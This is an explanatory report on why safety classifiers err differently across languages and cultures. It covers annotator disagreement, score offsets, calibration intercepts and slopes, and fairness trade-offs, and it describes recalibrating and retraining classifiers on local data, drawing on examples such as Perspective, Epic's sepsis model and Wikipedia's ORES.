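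All three studies used provocative material, and most ordinary messages would cause far less disagreement. But *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that culture also affects labels in general safety datasets not designed to bring out cultural differences. The paper cites earlier findings that raters' moral values and personal rating habits predict their labels better than their demographic groups do, though collecting that information is expensive.

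### Following a rule and giving an opinion

How much raters disagree also depends on what researchers ask them to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people. The first group said whether they personally found each tweet hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

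| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 74% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no difference, and people who received it seem to have followed their own views. Bui and Lee gave their raters a definition of hate speech and some examples, but no long rulebook, so their results probably reflect personal opinion too. HateDay used extensive guidelines and trained its raters until they agreed well on practice tweets. All three raters then gave the same label to 93.4% of tweets, though agreement is easier when nearly all tweets are harmless.

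Labels that follow a written rule can show whether a classifier applies a platform's policy correctly. If raters disagree, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the platform can fix both. But high agreement doesn't show that the rule suits the people it governs, because well-trained raters could consistently apply a rule that all of those people think is wrong.

Labels that record personal opinions can show whether a community would accept a classifier's decisions. Collecting them takes far more raters, and Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative sample needs dozens or even hundreds of people per message. Sincere minority views are also hard to tell from careless mistakes. Many datasets have neither detailed rules nor a representative sample of opinions, so a classifier's score on them is hard to interpret.

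The French test cases in the eleven-language comparison show that native speakers can disagree about what is hateful even when they are given a written definition. For *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), native-speaking experts wrote each case to be clearly hateful or clearly harmless under that definition. Three other native-speaking annotators then checked it, with instructions to follow the guidelines and set aside their own views. According to Tonneau and colleagues' survey of datasets, at least two of the three disagreed with the expert in 21% of French cases, compared with less than 1% of Italian ones. Of the supposedly harmless French cases that Sabadin and colleagues used, the annotators called 55% hateful.

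The experts reviewed the disagreements across all ten languages, concluded that the vast majority arose because annotators had not applied the guidelines, and kept every case. This is a plausible explanation for French, since a cultural difference between France and Italy is unlikely to be so large. But the French labels can't confirm it. If the annotators didn't follow the rule, their labels are a poor test of it, and the labels don't reliably measure French opinion either, because nobody asked the annotators for their own views. Researchers could settle the matter by training one new group of French speakers on the guidelines and asking another for their personal views. Until then, a classifier that lets these cases through is correct by the experts' judgment but wrong more than half the time by the annotators' labels.

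### Whose standard a classifier should follow

One proposal is to apply a single written standard everywhere. People can read the standard and object to it, and a platform can compare error rates between countries because "harmful" means the same thing in each. A single standard can also protect groups that are unpopular where they live. Davani and colleagues caution that even if a group finds more or less content offensive, this does not necessarily justify a different moderation policy for that group.

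Someone has to write the standard for what counts as harm. *Multilingual HateCheck* uses a definition that broadly follows American, British and European Union equality law, which it describes as a Western legal consensus. A platform that adopts this definition worldwide is choosing the values behind it, even if every rater applies the definition perfectly.

Raters also need local knowledge, which a shared standard cannot give them. Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why the two countries had labelled certain memes differently. About 31% of the explanations concerned history, politics or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Another 54% concerned social norms or sensitivity about minorities. Local raters could supply the missing knowledge while applying a shared rule, but where norms differ between countries and conflict,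 the rule has to favour one side.

Others want local people to decide what counts as harmful, partly because existing models lean towards American judgments. Bui and colleagues tested five models that read images and text, in 50 combinations of model, language and input. In 42, the model agreed with American raters more than with those of any other country. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched American labels 81% of the time and Singaporean ones 75%. Naming Singapore in the prompt did not help. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may adapt better, but a deployer would need local labels to find out.

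The best objection to local labels is that a local majority may label a minority's speech as harmful, or abuse of that minority as harmless. If a minority makes up 10% of a population and a majority vote of five randomly chosen residents decides each label, members of the minority will outnumber the others on fewer than one panel in 100. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared labels from members of the group a message was about with labels from outsiders. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and more often missed harm to Asian people.

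A deployer could give more weight to the views of the group a message is about, but its members may disagree with each other, and someone has to decide who belongs to it. "Local" is just as hard to define. Lee and colleagues point out that Singapore has Chinese, Malay and Indian communities, whose views a single national label may hide.

Sabadin and colleagues propose defining harm by what a message does. Asking a child to keep a secret from her parents, demanding money or cutting someone off from friends can be harmful in any language, although the words differ. They cite a study of 24 chat logs in which convicted groomers used praise, small talk and questions about daily life, none of which a list of offensive words would catch. The proposal is most convincing for scams and similar crimes, where a victim's loss of money is easy to establish.

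However, Sabadin and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in systems that judge behaviour, have not tested whether these systems work better across languages. Most research on grooming conversations is in English and involves adults posing as children. A system that judges behaviour must also read more of a private conversation, and people still have to decide what the behaviour is. Whether a relative's request for secrecy is suspicious depends partly on local ideas about family. For hate speech, judging behaviour may change little, because people who disagree about a joke often disagree about whether it attacks anyone.

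One compromise is to share a standard for the clearest harms and leave the rest to local judgment. Röttger and colleagues cite a survey in eight countries in which people everywhere considered support for mass murder very harmful but differed widely over sexually explicit language. In Southeast Asia, Tasawong and colleagues found strong agreement on which prompts were safe or harmful, but much less on a middle category called "sensitive". Part of that difference arose because a prompt could also be labeled "sensitive" when the raters failed to reach a majority.

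*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI models, uses one list of hazards for every country, but its raters judge each response within the local legal and social context. They record cultural appropriateness separately, so an answer can be rude without counting as dangerous. The local panels are small, with four raters for each of three language groups in India. The benchmark also counts encouragement of illegal acts as unsafe, so where the law punishes a minority's way of life, ordinary advice to a member of that minority could be labeled unsafe.

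## Why one threshold gives different errors in different groups

Two groups can agree completely about which messages are harmful and still get very different errors from the same classifier. Suppose one group's scores follow a bell curve centered on 0 for harmless messages and on 2 for harmful ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier flags every message that scores above 1. In a second group, something about the language adds 1 to every score, and in a third, something subtracts 1.

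| Group | Average harmless score | Average harmful score | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | 16% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Scores raised by 1 | 1 | 3 | 50% | 2% | 0.92 |
| Scores lowered by 1 | −1 | 1 | 2% | 50% | 0.92 |

AUROC stays the same because adding a constant to every score in a group does not change the order of those scores. A vendor who reported only the AUROC for each group would conclude that the classifier worked equally well for all three.

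Shifts like these can arise in training. A classifier raises the score of a message that contains something common in harmful examples, so if every message in a group contains it, all the group's scores rise. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) notes that toxicity models have learned to associate toxicity with the names of frequently attacked groups, such as "gay" and "muslim". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard model, warns that a classifier can learn a similar false association if its developers treat other languages and scripts mainly as ways for attackers to disguise harmful prompts. HaloGuard's developers therefore included both harmful and harmless prompts in 46 languages.

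Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw detect shifts by comparing scores across groups. One of their measures is the chance that a harmful comment from the rest of the data scores higher than a harmless comment from the group being tested. If the original group above is the rest of the data, this chance is only 0.76 for the group with raised scores, which suggests that the classifier may wrongly flag that group's harmless comments. Another measure is the chance that a harmful comment from the group scores higher than a harmless one from the rest of the data. It is 0.76 for the group with lowered scores, which suggests that the classifier may miss that group's harmful comments.

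### Calibration intercept and slope

Medical statisticians use two numbers, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope, to describe how predictions go wrong in a new group. Both use log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 88% has log-odds of 2 and 12% has log-odds of −2. Analysts take labelled cases from the new group and fit this equation:

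observed log-odds = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds

The intercept should be 0 and the slope 1, as Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration*. The model overestimates risk overall if the intercept is negative and underestimates it if the intercept is positive. A slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. Analysts usually estimate the intercept separately, with the slope held at 1, as in *Identification and validation of a chronic kidney disease prediction model*.

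Suppose that half of the messages in the original group are harmful. A message with a score of *x* then has log-odds of 2*x* − 2 of being harmful, so a message at the threshold of 1 has a 50% chance of being harmful. In the group with raised scores, a message with the same score has a 12% chance, which gives an intercept of −2. The table compares this group with four others.

| New group | Intercept | Slope | AUROC | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed |
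|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores raised by 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.92 | 50% | 2% |
| Scores lowered by 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 2% | 50% |
| Original scores, but only 12% of messages harmful | −2 | 1 | 0.92 | 16% | 16% |
| Averages closer together (0.5 and 1.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 31% | 31% |
| Every score twice as far from the threshold | 0 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 16% | 16% |

An intercept of −2 can therefore mean either that the scores are too high or that harm is rarer. A deployer can tell which by looking only at harmless messages, whose scores rise only in the first case. A slope of 0.5 can likewise mean either that the classifier is worse at separating harmful messages from harmless ones or that it is only overconfident. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, caution that the slope does not necessarily measure calibration, although 30 of the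 40 papers they examined interpreted it that way.

Hospital models often have poor intercepts and slopes in new places. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing blocked heart arteries that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it in Innsbruck, Austria. The intercept means that the model overestimated the odds of disease by a factor of about 2.8. Lower prevalence cannot explain this, because the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than among the patients used to build the model (31%). *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* reports average slopes between 0.37 and 0.85 for four COVID-19 models tested in low- and middle-income countries. Even for the model with the best average, the slope in a new country could plausibly fall between 0.45 and 1.25.

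### Score offsets in real classifiers

Perspective gives higher toxicity scores to German text than to comparable text in other languages. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) scored 2.7 million random tweets from eleven European countries. The median was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and about 0.023 in the other countries. To check whether German speakers were ruder, the researchers machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Italian tweets scored about the same after translation into English, which suggests that the drop didn't come from translation software softening insults. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English summaries of the same pages.

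At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove ten times as many of the vaccine tweets in German as in English translation. The cause is unclear. A handful of exact values made up more than 10% of all the German scores, which suggests a fault in the model, but Nogara and colleagues found no words or characters that explained it. They had no human labels for the tweets, so they could not measure the false-positive rate or how well Perspective ranked German tweets. They collected the scores in 2022 and 2023, and Jigsaw may have changed the model since.

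Perspective's offsets also vary from sentence to sentence. Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, translated 50 toxic English sentences into five languages and found higher average scores in German and Portuguese than in English. In Portuguese, 34 of the 50 scored higher, but some scored much lower. A call to get rid of all Hindus scored 0.74 in English and 0.28 in Portuguese, while a demand that queer people keep out scored 0.47 in English and 0.80 in Portuguese. A threshold of 0.7 would catch only the first in English and only the second in Portuguese. Subtracting a constant from every Portuguese score would not remove these differences.

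The open toxicity classifier in the eleven-language test had even larger offsets. Sabadin and colleagues report that its typical score on harmless cases ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese, which was not one of its listed training languages. In French, it flagged 42% of harmless cases and missed 54% of implicit hate. In Portuguese, it flagged 58% of harmless cases and missed 25% of implicit hate. A shift in scores would produce this pattern, but the classifier also ranked cases poorly. Its AUROC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, so no threshold would have worked well in either language.

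A model's confidence can also be lower outside English, so a fixed threshold rejects more of its correct answers. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial systems on requests to a digital assistant. The system handled a request automatically if its confidence was at least 0.9 and passed it to a person otherwise. One model correctly interpreted a question about the time with confidence 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English request went through automatically. Across 1,000 requests in 51 languages, when a model was right in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average.

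A standard measure of calibration did not detect this gap in one of the three models. A well-calibrated model is less confident in a language where it is less accurate, so it can still send more of that language's requests to a person. These models were not safety classifiers, but a platform that removes content automatically only when its model is very confident could leave more abuse in Javanese waiting for review, even when the model has classified it correctly.

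A model's confidence may also fall too little when its accuracy drops. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models of this kind in 13 languages other than English. Accuracy always fell, but confidence fell only about half as far as it should have, so a threshold calibrated on English no longer gave the expected error rate.

### Testing for a trade-off across languages

If languages differ only in how far their scores have shifted, the languages with the most wrongful flags should have the fewest misses. Sabadin and colleagues test this by ranking the eleven languages on each error rate and correlating the two rankings. In the invented example at the start of this section, the correlation would be −1 because the two rankings of the groups are exact opposites.

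The correlation was −0.91 for the word list and −0.73 for the toxicity classifier. The word list covers English much better than Arabic. It flagged 53% of harmless cases in English and 4% in Arabic, but missed 61% of implicit hate in English and all of it in Arabic. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the toxicity classifier's trade-off to calibration, because its typical scores differed greatly between languages. Word-list coverage in one system and typical scores in the other largely determined whether a language's speakers faced more wrongful flags or more missed hate.

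The guard models showed no such trade-off. The correlation was −0.23 for the small Qwen3Guard, which is not clearly different from zero with only eleven languages, and about −0.20 for the larger version, based on the published error rates. For PolyGuard it was 0.24, or 0.65 without romanised Hindi, partly because PolyGuard did badly on both measures in Arabic.

A near-zero correlation between false-alarm and miss rates across languages does not show that a classifier understands what messages mean. Random guessing in every language would also produce no trade-off. The correlation can also be near zero because two effects cancel out. A shift in scores moves the two error rates in opposite directions, while poor ranking in some languages can raise both. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 40% to 50% of harmless cases in ten of the languages, while its miss rate varied widely. Sabadin and colleagues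 therefore use AUROC to judge whether a classifier can recognise harm, and the correlation only to describe how its errors vary across languages.

### Why precision and both error rates cannot all be equal

Even a classifier without any offset cannot normally give two groups the same precision, miss rate and false-positive rate if harm is more common in one of them. This follows from the earlier formula for precision. With *p* for prevalence, *m* for the miss rate and *v* for precision, solving it for the false-positive rate *f* gives:

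*f* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that if two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different prevalence, their false-positive rates must differ. This holds unless the system flags no harmless messages or catches no harmful ones.

Suppose a platform wants 50% precision and a 20% miss rate in both India and Kenya, where Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 1.7% and 0.2% of tweets are hateful. Out of 100,000 Indian tweets, 1,700 are hateful and the system catches 1,360. At 50% precision, it also flags 1,360 of the 98,300 harmless tweets, or 1.4%. Out of 100,000 Kenyan tweets, it catches 160 of the 200 hateful ones and flags 160 of the 99,800 harmless ones, or 0.16%. The table also shows the results of equalising a different pair of quantities.

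| Equal in both countries | Quantity that differs | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (50%) and miss rate (20%) | False-positive rate | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| Miss rate (20%) and false-positive rate (1.4%) | Precision | 50% | 10% |
| Precision (50%) and false-positive rate (0.16%) | Miss rate | 91% | 20% |

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores without a threshold. They consider three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, harmless cases have the same average score in both groups, and so do harmful cases. Call the harmless average *x* and the harmful average *y*. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its prevalence, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to:

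*x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

If *p* differs between the groups, *x* and *y* can be the same in both only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a classifier can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal between the groups.

In the first row of the table, the system would be more than eight times as likely to flag a harmless Indian tweet as a harmless Kenyan one, even though prevalence in the two countries differs by only 1.5 percentage points and the false-positive rates by about 1.2. On a large platform, a 1.2-point difference in false-positive rates adds up to many wrongful flags.

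This mathematics became prominent through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that high-risk scores had about the same precision for both groups. Both claims were correct, and since 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, equal precision had to come with some difference in error rates.

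But unequal prevalence does not explain every gap. In the invented example, the group with raised scores has a false-positive rate of 50% even if its prevalence is the same as the original group's. Prevalence also cannot explain why Perspective gives the same tweets higher scores in German than in English.

### Which quantity should be equal

Borkan and colleagues favour a standard close to "equality of odds", under which each group has the same false-positive rate and the same miss rate. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend any single standard, but they explain that this one is appealing because harmless people in one group have done nothing to deserve higher scores than harmless people in another. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) compares false-positive rates in a production system but allows for some groups having harder cases. This allowance seems reasonable for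 a gaming forum full of banter, but more doubtful if the cases are hard only because the classifier never learned a dialect, since the adjustment would then hide that failure.

Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues at Facebook (2021) objected in *Fairness On The Ground* that equalising error rates can hurt the people it is meant to help. They cite research on lending in which equal miss rates across races would predictably lower some Black borrowers' credit scores. They prefer to check "prevalence at the threshold", the share of harmful cases among those that score at the threshold. If this share is 50% in one group and 10% in another, then for each correct flag at the threshold, the system makes one wrongful flag in the first group and nine in the second.

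The same score can imply a different chance of hate in India and Kenya even when the classifier's error rates are equal. If hateful tweets have the same distribution of scores in both countries, and harmless tweets do too, a single threshold gives both countries the same error rates. But because hate is rarer in Kenya, a score that implies a 50% chance of hate in India implies only about a 10% chance in Kenya. To make the threshold correspond to a 50% chance in both countries, the platform would have to raise it in Kenya, which would flag fewer harmless tweets but miss more hate.

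Precision is a less exact check than prevalence at the threshold, because it also includes blatant cases far above the threshold. A group that posts a lot of blatant abuse could have high precision even if the system flagged too many of its borderline posts. But prevalence at the threshold can be equal in two languages even if the classifier catches most of the abuse in one and almost none in the other. Both checks, like a comparison of error rates, also depend on correct labels.

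A wrongful flag harms the author of a post, while missed abuse harms its target, who may belong to another group. A platform that compares error rates only by the author's group could therefore overlook a community that receives a lot of abuse from outsiders.

Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Bakalar and colleagues similarly separate choosing a trade-off from measuring it. They recommend listing the harms and benefits for each group, choosing explicitly between them, and then checking whether the system does what was chosen. The harm of a wrongful flag depends on what happens next. If the system only sends the post to a reviewer, a wrongful flag mainly takes up the reviewer's time, and prevalence at the threshold is a good guide to where that time is best spent. If the system deletes the post or blocks the request, the harm falls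 on the author, and equal precision does little for a group whose harmless messages are eight times as likely to be removed.

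## Recalibrating and retraining a classifier on local data

After deciding which errors matter most, a deployer can use local data to adjust the classifier to its own users. The table lists the main remedies, starting with those that need the least data. *L* is the log-odds of the vendor's score and *L*′ is the corrected value.

| Remedy | Formula | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Flag if the score exceeds a locally chosen *t* | Harmless cases to control wrongful flags, harmful cases to control misses |
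| Correct the intercept | *L*′ = *a* + *L* | About 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases, or just the local prevalence if nothing else has changed |
| Correct the intercept and slope | *L*′ = *a* + *bL* | Preferably 200 of each |
| Refit or fine-tune | Same inputs, new weights | About ten harmful cases per input for a small model, often thousands of examples for a language model |
| Build a new model | New inputs and new weights | Usually more than for refitting |

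The numbers are rules of thumb, mostly from medicine. The first three remedies are forms of recalibration, so they leave the ranking of cases unchanged.

### Correcting the threshold, intercept and slope

A deployer that wants to flag only 1% of harmless messages can take a random sample of local messages that reviewers have judged harmless and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. With a sample of 1,000, only ten messages lie above the threshold, so the true false-positive rate could be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

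Controlling the miss rate is harder because harmful messages are rare. If the deployer has ten of them and sets the threshold so that nine score above it, the true sensitivity could be from 55% to 97%. With 100 harmful messages and 90 above the threshold, the range is 82% to 94%. At a prevalence of 0.7%, reviewers would have to label about 14,000 random messages to find 100 harmful ones.

If only the prevalence has changed, the deployer can correct every score once it has estimated the local prevalence. The new intercept is:

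*a* = ln(local odds / training odds)

For example, a well-calibrated model whose training data was 30% harmful might give a message a score of 0.90 when running where 0.7% of messages are harmful. The odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), are 9 for the score, 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429 for the training data and 0.007 / 0.993 = 0.00705 for the local data. The correction multiplies the score's odds by 0.00705 / 0.429 = 0.0164 (*a* = −4.11). The corrected odds are 9 × 0.0164 = 0.148, which is a probability of 0.148 / 1.148, or about 0.13.

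A message that looked almost certainly harmful is therefore probably harmless. To act only on messages with at least a 50% chance of being harmful, the deployer could correct all the scores and use a threshold of 0.5, or keep the original scores and raise the threshold to 0.984. Both options flag the same messages. Correcting the scores is more useful if the deployer also uses them to order a review queue that mixes several languages, because each language may need a different correction.

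If other things may have changed too, the deployer can estimate *a* from labelled local cases by finding the value that makes the corrected probabilities add up to the number of harmful cases. The standard error of *a* is at least 1 / √(number of harmful cases). With 100 harmful cases, the 95% range is at least ±0.2, or a factor of about 1.2 in the odds.

Changing the intercept would probably be enough to recalibrate a model that predicts radiation pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lungs after radiotherapy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, built the model on 580 lung-cancer patients and tested it on 100 at another centre. Its AUROC was 0.71 on the original patients and 0.72 at the new centre, so it ranked patients as well as before. At the new centre, its calibration slope was 1.13 and its intercept was −1.04,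 which means it overestimated the odds of pneumonitis by a factor of about 2.8. Subtracting 1.04 from every log-odds would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 26%. Chen and colleagues proposed this correction but did not make it. Only 25 of the 100 patients developed pneumonitis, so the ideal correction could easily differ from −1.04 by 0.45 or more.

Pneumonitis was less common at the second centre (25% against 31%), but this explains only about −0.3 of the intercept. The model may have overestimated risk at the first centre too. Its Brier score there (the average squared error of its predictions) was 0.215, slightly worse than the 0.213 it would have scored by predicting 31% for everyone, although Chen and colleagues report near-perfect calibration in that group. Correcting the intercept helps regardless of why the predictions are too high.

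Recalibrating a model with a linear formula cannot raise its AUROC, because the patients stay in the same order. One model predicts, before treatment starts, whether radiotherapy and chemotherapy will destroy the whole of a rectal tumour. Its developers had reported an AUROC of 0.78, but Paredes Cotoré and Fernández López (2026), in *Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer*, found only 0.62 among 348 patients at their Spanish hospital. The best-fitting correction was *L*′ = −1.35 + 0.57*L*, where *L* is the score calculated from the published effects, so the effects in the new patients were just over half as strong as published. The −1.35 does not show how far off the original predictions were, because the developers never published an intercept.

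After this correction, predicted and observed rates agreed, but AUROC was still 0.62. The corrected predictions ranged only from about 12% to 31%, so no patient's predicted chance of responding was high enough for doctors to plan to avoid surgery.

The researchers then refitted the model to their own patients using the same six inputs, a kind of check that Rockenschaub and colleagues had suggested for hospitals. They had 73 complete responses, or about 12 per input, which is above the usual minimum. The AUROC was 0.60 after they corrected for overfitting. This indicates that the inputs contain too little information, so refitting them on more patients would probably not have helped much.

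### Retraining on local examples

Retraining is more promising for text classifiers, because the text often contains information that the classifier does not use. Guard models ranked romanised Hindi messages barely better than chance, though native speakers could judge most of them. Kabir and colleagues' Bangla classifier did badly on romanised prompts until they added romanised examples to its training data.

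Refitting a small model means estimating new weights for its inputs. If local data are scarce, developers can add a penalty for moving far from the old weights, *w*₀, and choose the new weights *w* that minimise:

error on local cases + λ‖*w* − *w*₀‖²

With a large λ the model barely changes, and with a small λ the local cases largely determine the result.

Fine-tuning a language model means continuing its training on local examples. One common method, low-rank adaptation, freezes each of the chosen weight matrices *W* and learns a small correction to it:

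*W*′ = *W* + (α / *r*)*BA*

*B* has only *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix, *r* = 16 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 4 million. *IndicGuard* used this method with *r* = 16, which let its developers train the model on two modest graphics cards.

### Epic Sepsis Model version 2

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is a large test of local tuning. Epic released it in 2022, after outside researchers had found that version 1 performed poorly. Hospitals could update the new version's parameters using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

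*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own data before using it. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score threshold each would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis | AUROC | Score for 60% sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
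|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and, with thresholds set for the same sensitivity, a precision of 7% to 14%. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2 in its own tests at three sites, so this time the company's figures were close to those of outside researchers. Version 2 still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

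But tuning did not produce a threshold that all four systems could share. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. Even perfect calibration everywhere would not guarantee a common threshold, because a system with many subtle sepsis cases needs a lower threshold to catch 60% of its cases than a system where most patients with sepsis have obvious signs.

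Precision also remained low, so staff would have had to assess four to eight patients to find one with sepsis. Oregon had the highest precision, despite a false-positive rate three times MetroHealth's, because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon.

The 60% figure also excludes some of the earliest cases. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis during that time. These patients made up from 10% of sepsis cases at Emory to 30% at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

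The study can't show how much of the improvement came from local tuning. Version 2 also uses a different type of algorithm, and Epic had addressed several criticisms of version 1's design. Separating these effects would require running an untuned copy of version 2 on the same patients, and no site in the study had one.

### Local thresholds on Wikipedia

Vendors of safety classifiers sometimes suggest thresholds for different kinds of deployer. Khoros, which sells software for online communities, recommends about 75% for professional networks and growing gaming communities, and above 80% for healthcare, financial advice or content involving minors. These are reasonable starting points, but a deployer still has to label local messages to measure the error rates at those thresholds.

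Wikipedia's volunteers have used classifiers with local thresholds for years. ORES, a scoring service for Wikipedia, estimated how likely each edit was to be damaging and how likely the editor was to have acted in good faith. People could choose a target, such as the highest recall with at least 90% precision, and the software found the threshold that met it. In an example from *More better model information and threshold optimizations*, a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' public task tracker, a threshold of 0.148 caught 91% of damaging edits and left volunteers with about a quarter of all edits to check. A much higher threshold of 0.94 gave 90% precision but caught only 8.3% of damaging edits, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Fine-tune and finalize ORES score ranges for the Quality and Intent filters* (2016).

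The developers warned that these numbers would change whenever they rebuilt a model. After one update, no available threshold for the Finnish good-faith model gave even 15% precision, and some filters disappeared from the page where volunteers check recent edits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Updated ORES models can no longer satisfy configured threshold requirements* lists Hebrew, Persian and Russian models with similar problems. The developers noticed only because another page was producing error notices. A fixed numerical threshold might not have caused any error, and the filter would have kept running with much worse results.

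According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Formalize fallback rules for automatically determining ORES threshold levels*, the models for small or new language editions were also sometimes too weak to meet the standard targets. In those cases, a developer adjusted the thresholds by eye.

A newer tool, Automoderator, automatically undoes edits that score above a threshold each Wikipedia community sets. Chris Albon, describing the tool's development at the Wikimedia Foundation, put the Turkish threshold at about 0.985, so the tool acts there only on edits very likely to be vandalism. Administrators can switch it off and track its estimated false-positive rate on a dashboard. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, its developers added a mode in 2026 in which it only records what it would have done. A community can use those records to check a threshold before the tool undoes any edits, much as Patel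 and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently first.

### Local policies and regional guard models

If a community has different rules about what is harmful, a deployer can give a guard model such as gpt-oss-safeguard a written local policy. This requires no retraining, and they can change the policy the same day if the rules change. The deployer still needs labelled local cases to test whether the model applies the policy correctly.

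However, a written policy cannot make a model better at a language. In the African test by Abdullahi and colleagues, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did much worse when the policy and conversation were in an African language than when both were in English. Local policies are therefore most useful in languages the model already handles well.

Some developers try to solve both problems by training regional guard models on local languages and kinds of harm. *IndicGuard*'s developers fine-tuned a small Google model on about 25,000 examples in each of eleven languages, ten of them Indian. In their own test, the fine-tuned model scored 0.85 on prompts about culturally specific harms, against 0.82 for CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual guard model. Singapore's government technology agency took a similar approach with LionGuard, a classifier for Singlish, the local variety of English. Its developers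 reported that it outperformed widely used moderation services on Singlish text.

*IndicGuard*'s training data is less local than the model's purpose suggests. Google Translate produced most of the text, from English for general harms and from Hindi for culturally specific ones. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so the evaluation was an internal validation. In Kabir and colleagues' independent test, the model missed most unsafe prompts in romanised Bangla. Most of the gain may also come from something other than cultural knowledge, because adding the culturally specific examples to the general training data raised the score on user prompts across all languages only from 0.820 to 0.821.

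The opposite approach is to train on a few widely used languages and rely on the model to generalise. In *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025), researchers at Repello AI sorted 100 languages into eight groups by how similarly an existing multilingual model represented the same sentences in each language. They trained a small classifier on 13 of the languages, with at least one from every group, and presented it as covering all 100.

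To see whether local training data would have helped, Bansal and Mishra compared a classifier trained on Hindi with classifiers trained on two smaller languages of the same group. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Test language | Trained on Hindi | Trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 83.9 | 84.7 |
| Sindhi | 86.1 | 85.6 |

Training on the test language itself made almost no difference. The classifier trained on Hindi also did better overall, averaging 85.6 across 15 languages, compared with 78.0 for the one trained on Sindhi.

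These results suggest that a deployer may not need labelled examples in every language to catch requests that are harmful everywhere. They are weak evidence about local slang or local forms of abuse, because the training examples and the tests were both machine translations from English. Translating an English prompt into Assamese adds no knowledge of Assam, so training on such translations could add little to training on the Hindi version. On a separate dataset about local cultural norms, which did not rely on translation, the smaller version of CREST scored 69, the larger one 57, and the best model in the comparison 77.

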